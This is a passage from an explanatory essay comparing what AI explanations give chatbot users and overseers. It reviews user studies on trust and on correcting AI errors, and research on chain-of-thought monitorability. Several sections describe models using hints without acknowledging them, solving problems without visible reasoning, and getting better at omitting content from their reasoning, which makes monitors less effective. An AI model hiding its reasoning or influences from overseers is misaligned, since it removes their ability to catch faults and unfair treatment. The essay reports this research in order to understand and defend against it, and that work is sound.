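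Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both rates are higher than in the earlier study, where models almost never acknowledged such influences, but the two studies used different tests.

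A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation is hard to do that way if the model has to work through it in steps. This is the main reason to expect written reasoning to be more revealing on hard problems, and by late 2026 it had become weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

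### Ratings of understanding and trust

Language models may be more useful for describing other systems, since many people find attribution charts hard to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts and images from methods such as SHAP and LIME. These explained models that predicted credit risk, heart attacks, demand for rental bikes and other outcomes. Participants saw each one twice, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the model worked and how much they trusted its prediction.

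The explanations raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and the rating for trust from 3.76 to 4.01, and both ratings rose in all seven cases. They rose most among people who rarely used explainable AI tools. This is encouraging if the explanations were right, but these people were presumably also the least able to notice a wrong one.

Neither gain shows that anyone would make better decisions. Participants never had to predict a model's output or decide whether to follow it, so their sense of understanding more may have been mistaken. The experiment also didn't vary how good the models were, so it can't show whether the extra trust was warranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test.

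Some of the gain in trust may have had little to do with the charts. Truss and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end each explanation with how the chart helps users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The explanation beside a circuit-board heatmap from Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment cited the workers' gain in accuracy, which participants did not see when they had only the heatmap. Someone who reads this has a reason to trust the system more without understanding it any better. One such sentence can't account for the whole effect, since the average gain in trust stayed between 0.23 and 0.28 whichever of the seven cases the researchers left out. But when an explanation includes one, the study is comparing a chart alone with a chart accompanied by a recommendation.

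Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove one caused the other. A participant who liked the text could have rated both higher.

In an earlier run of the experiment, in October 2025, a separate group of 63 people received explanations written by the much older GPT-4o. Understanding rose by 0.43 points and trust by 0.30, so the older model did at least as well. Perhaps both models explain such charts equally well, or perhaps ratings of this kind barely reflect the quality of an explanation.

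### Correcting the AI's wrong answers

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured decisions as well as ratings. The participants, science and engineering students, earned money for each right answer. In the first experiment, 27 of them solved visual puzzles by picking the missing picture in a grid of abstract shapes. They first answered alone, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap.

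The students' accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without improving their accuracy.

In the second experiment, 100 other students each attempted ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group of 20 had no help and got 24.6% right. The other groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one addition, such as an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the probability that the AI gave to each option. The third experiment gave 80 students logic questions like those in the US law school admission test. Every group had help, and one saw explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study. The design was otherwise the same.

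| Task and help | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's answer with written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
| Visual puzzles, AI's answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer with written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
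| Logic questions, AI's answer with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and find the right one. On the visual puzzles, students with written explanations corrected wrong answers in 13 of 80 cases, compared with 30 of 80 for students with probabilities. The differences between the groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly either. The explanations and the probabilities also came from two different AI models, so the four wrong answers may not have been the same ones, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

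On the logic questions, the result was reversed. Students given written explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers, corrected more of its wrong ones and were significantly more accurate than every other group. They were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit logic questions, which are themselves written arguments, better than questions about shapes, where the reader has to translate the text back into shapes. This agrees with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of the effort of checking. A student can compare an explanation of a logic question with the passage and find the step that doesn't follow, and a bad argument for a wrong answer may even point to the right one. The probabilities were also less useful on the logic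 questions, because the AI often gave wrong answers a very high probability. The experiments can't separate these causes, because the task, the AI model and the quality of the explanations all changed together.

The students' ratings were not a reliable guide to these results. On the visual puzzles, students corrected fewer than half as many mistakes with the written explanations as with the probabilities, but rated the two almost equally for understanding (4.10 and 4.21 out of 5).

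### Warnings for overseers

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants to know whether the answer is sound. An overseer, who is responsible for noticing when an AI system goes wrong, has more use for a warning of problems. The overseer may be the system's developer, the company that deploys it or a public body that tests it. Noticing problems has become harder as companies deploy AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision.

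AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Effective monitoring lets overseers notice mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies without reading everything themselves. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), companies typically have one advanced AI system monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes to plan them. The recipient of an explanation may therefore be a program, for which a pleasant style has no value.

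*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). If a language model handled the bank's applications, an overseer might ask whether an applicant's surname affected a refusal, or whether the model looked up the debt ratio. The paper measures monitorability by how accurately a monitor can predict the answers to such questions. This resembles Hase and Bansal's simulation tests, but the students in those tests predicted a model's outputs, while a monitor may have to infer the reasons for them.

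Written reasoning can be good at alerting an overseer to faults and still give an applicant little reassurance. Suppose the bank's language model handles 10,000 applications and wrongly counts the surname against 100 applicants. Its reasoning mentions the surname in 25 of those cases and in no others. An overseer who searches for the mentions finds 25 real faults, which is enough to start an investigation. But the model also counted the surname against 75 of the other 9,975 applicants without mentioning it. An applicant who sees no mention of the surname learns only that the chance of this fault in their own case is about 0.75% instead of 1%.

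In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and other organizations recommended that developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of intended misbehavior, alongside other safety methods. They granted that some misbehavior would go unnoticed. They also warned that this source of information might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

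AISI's tests suggest that the warning was justified. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In the surname example, if the model began to mention the surname in 2 of the 100 cases instead of 25, the overseer would lose most of the warnings even though the number of faults had not changed.

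OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for causes of this decline. It uses two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predicted ordinary text better after initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Later training, in which a model learns from rewards or from text written by other models, could increase its control. Wang and colleagues call the measures imperfect but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. This is a problem for developers, because better text prediction is one of their main goals. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further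 evidence for the link and calls on all leading AI companies to publish their own figures.

The evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning has also changed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when researchers told them to. They still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网科技 reports, and AISI gives no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. The March result was probably right about the models of the time, but it could not show that later models would also lack control.

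Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its output. Monitorability improved in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less revealing. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without this problem. It treats informativeness as a measurable target, which the field rarely had in 2019. But reasoning can help a reader predict an answer without giving the real reasons for it, so such training may help more with noticing a bad output than with tracing its cause.

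Outsiders would also need to know when monitoring has stopped working. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes that companies report an indicator for each. As in Langer and colleagues' account of how explanations help stakeholders, a failure of one condition undermines the later ones. If several indicators raise a warning at once, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

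Anthropic's interpretability team is preparing for written reasoning to become less useful. Lindsey gives this as one reason for the team's shift toward near-term safety work, and treats building monitors that inspect a network's internal activity as more urgent. Another reason is that investigations after an incident often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward practical problems on which experiments can measure progress.

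Some of Anthropic's new tools translate a network's internal activity into text. The company already uses monitors based on them, though its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. As with the bank's letter, one system describes another in fluent prose, but here there is no four-line formula to check for false sentences.

### Chatbot users and overseers compared

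Trust, information and fairness mean different things to a person who uses a chatbot and to someone who oversees it.

| | Chatbot user | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | whether to act on this answer | whether to deploy the system, and how much to let it do without approval |
| Information | something to check the answer against, such as a step in an argument or the source of a figure | signs of a mistake, an unauthorized action or an influence that should not be there |
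| Fairness | whether someone else would have received a different answer | whether the system treats groups differently over many answers |

A user's trust can be limited to a single answer, and often should be. The students with logic questions did not need to know how ChatGPT worked in general if they could see that one argument failed. But an overseer's trust has to cover cases nobody has seen yet. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, bases this trust on audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Explanations can contribute to each, but an overseer who relied on them alone could not tell what they left out.

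Users and overseers also want different things from the same text. A user may prefer a short, confident summary. An overseer would rather have the model's untidy notes, including its mistakes, because a fault is more likely to show there. If a company rewarded its model for reasoning that users enjoy reading, it would risk getting the appealing but false explanations that Lipton warned of in 2016. It could avoid some of this conflict by giving users a separate summary and leaving the notes as they are.

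Users are less able than overseers to detect unfairness in a model's answers. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request, and it suggests less than it would to a man. Its reasoning may cite sensible factors such as the job market and her experience, much as the models in Turpin's study gave other reasons for stereotyped answers. She has no second answer to compare with the one she received. An overseer can submit the same request several hundred times, changing only the sex, and compare the average figures without reading any explanation. This test would miss a proxy for sex, such as a women's college on her résumé, but a mention of the college in the model's written reasoning could be the first clue that it affected the suggested salary.
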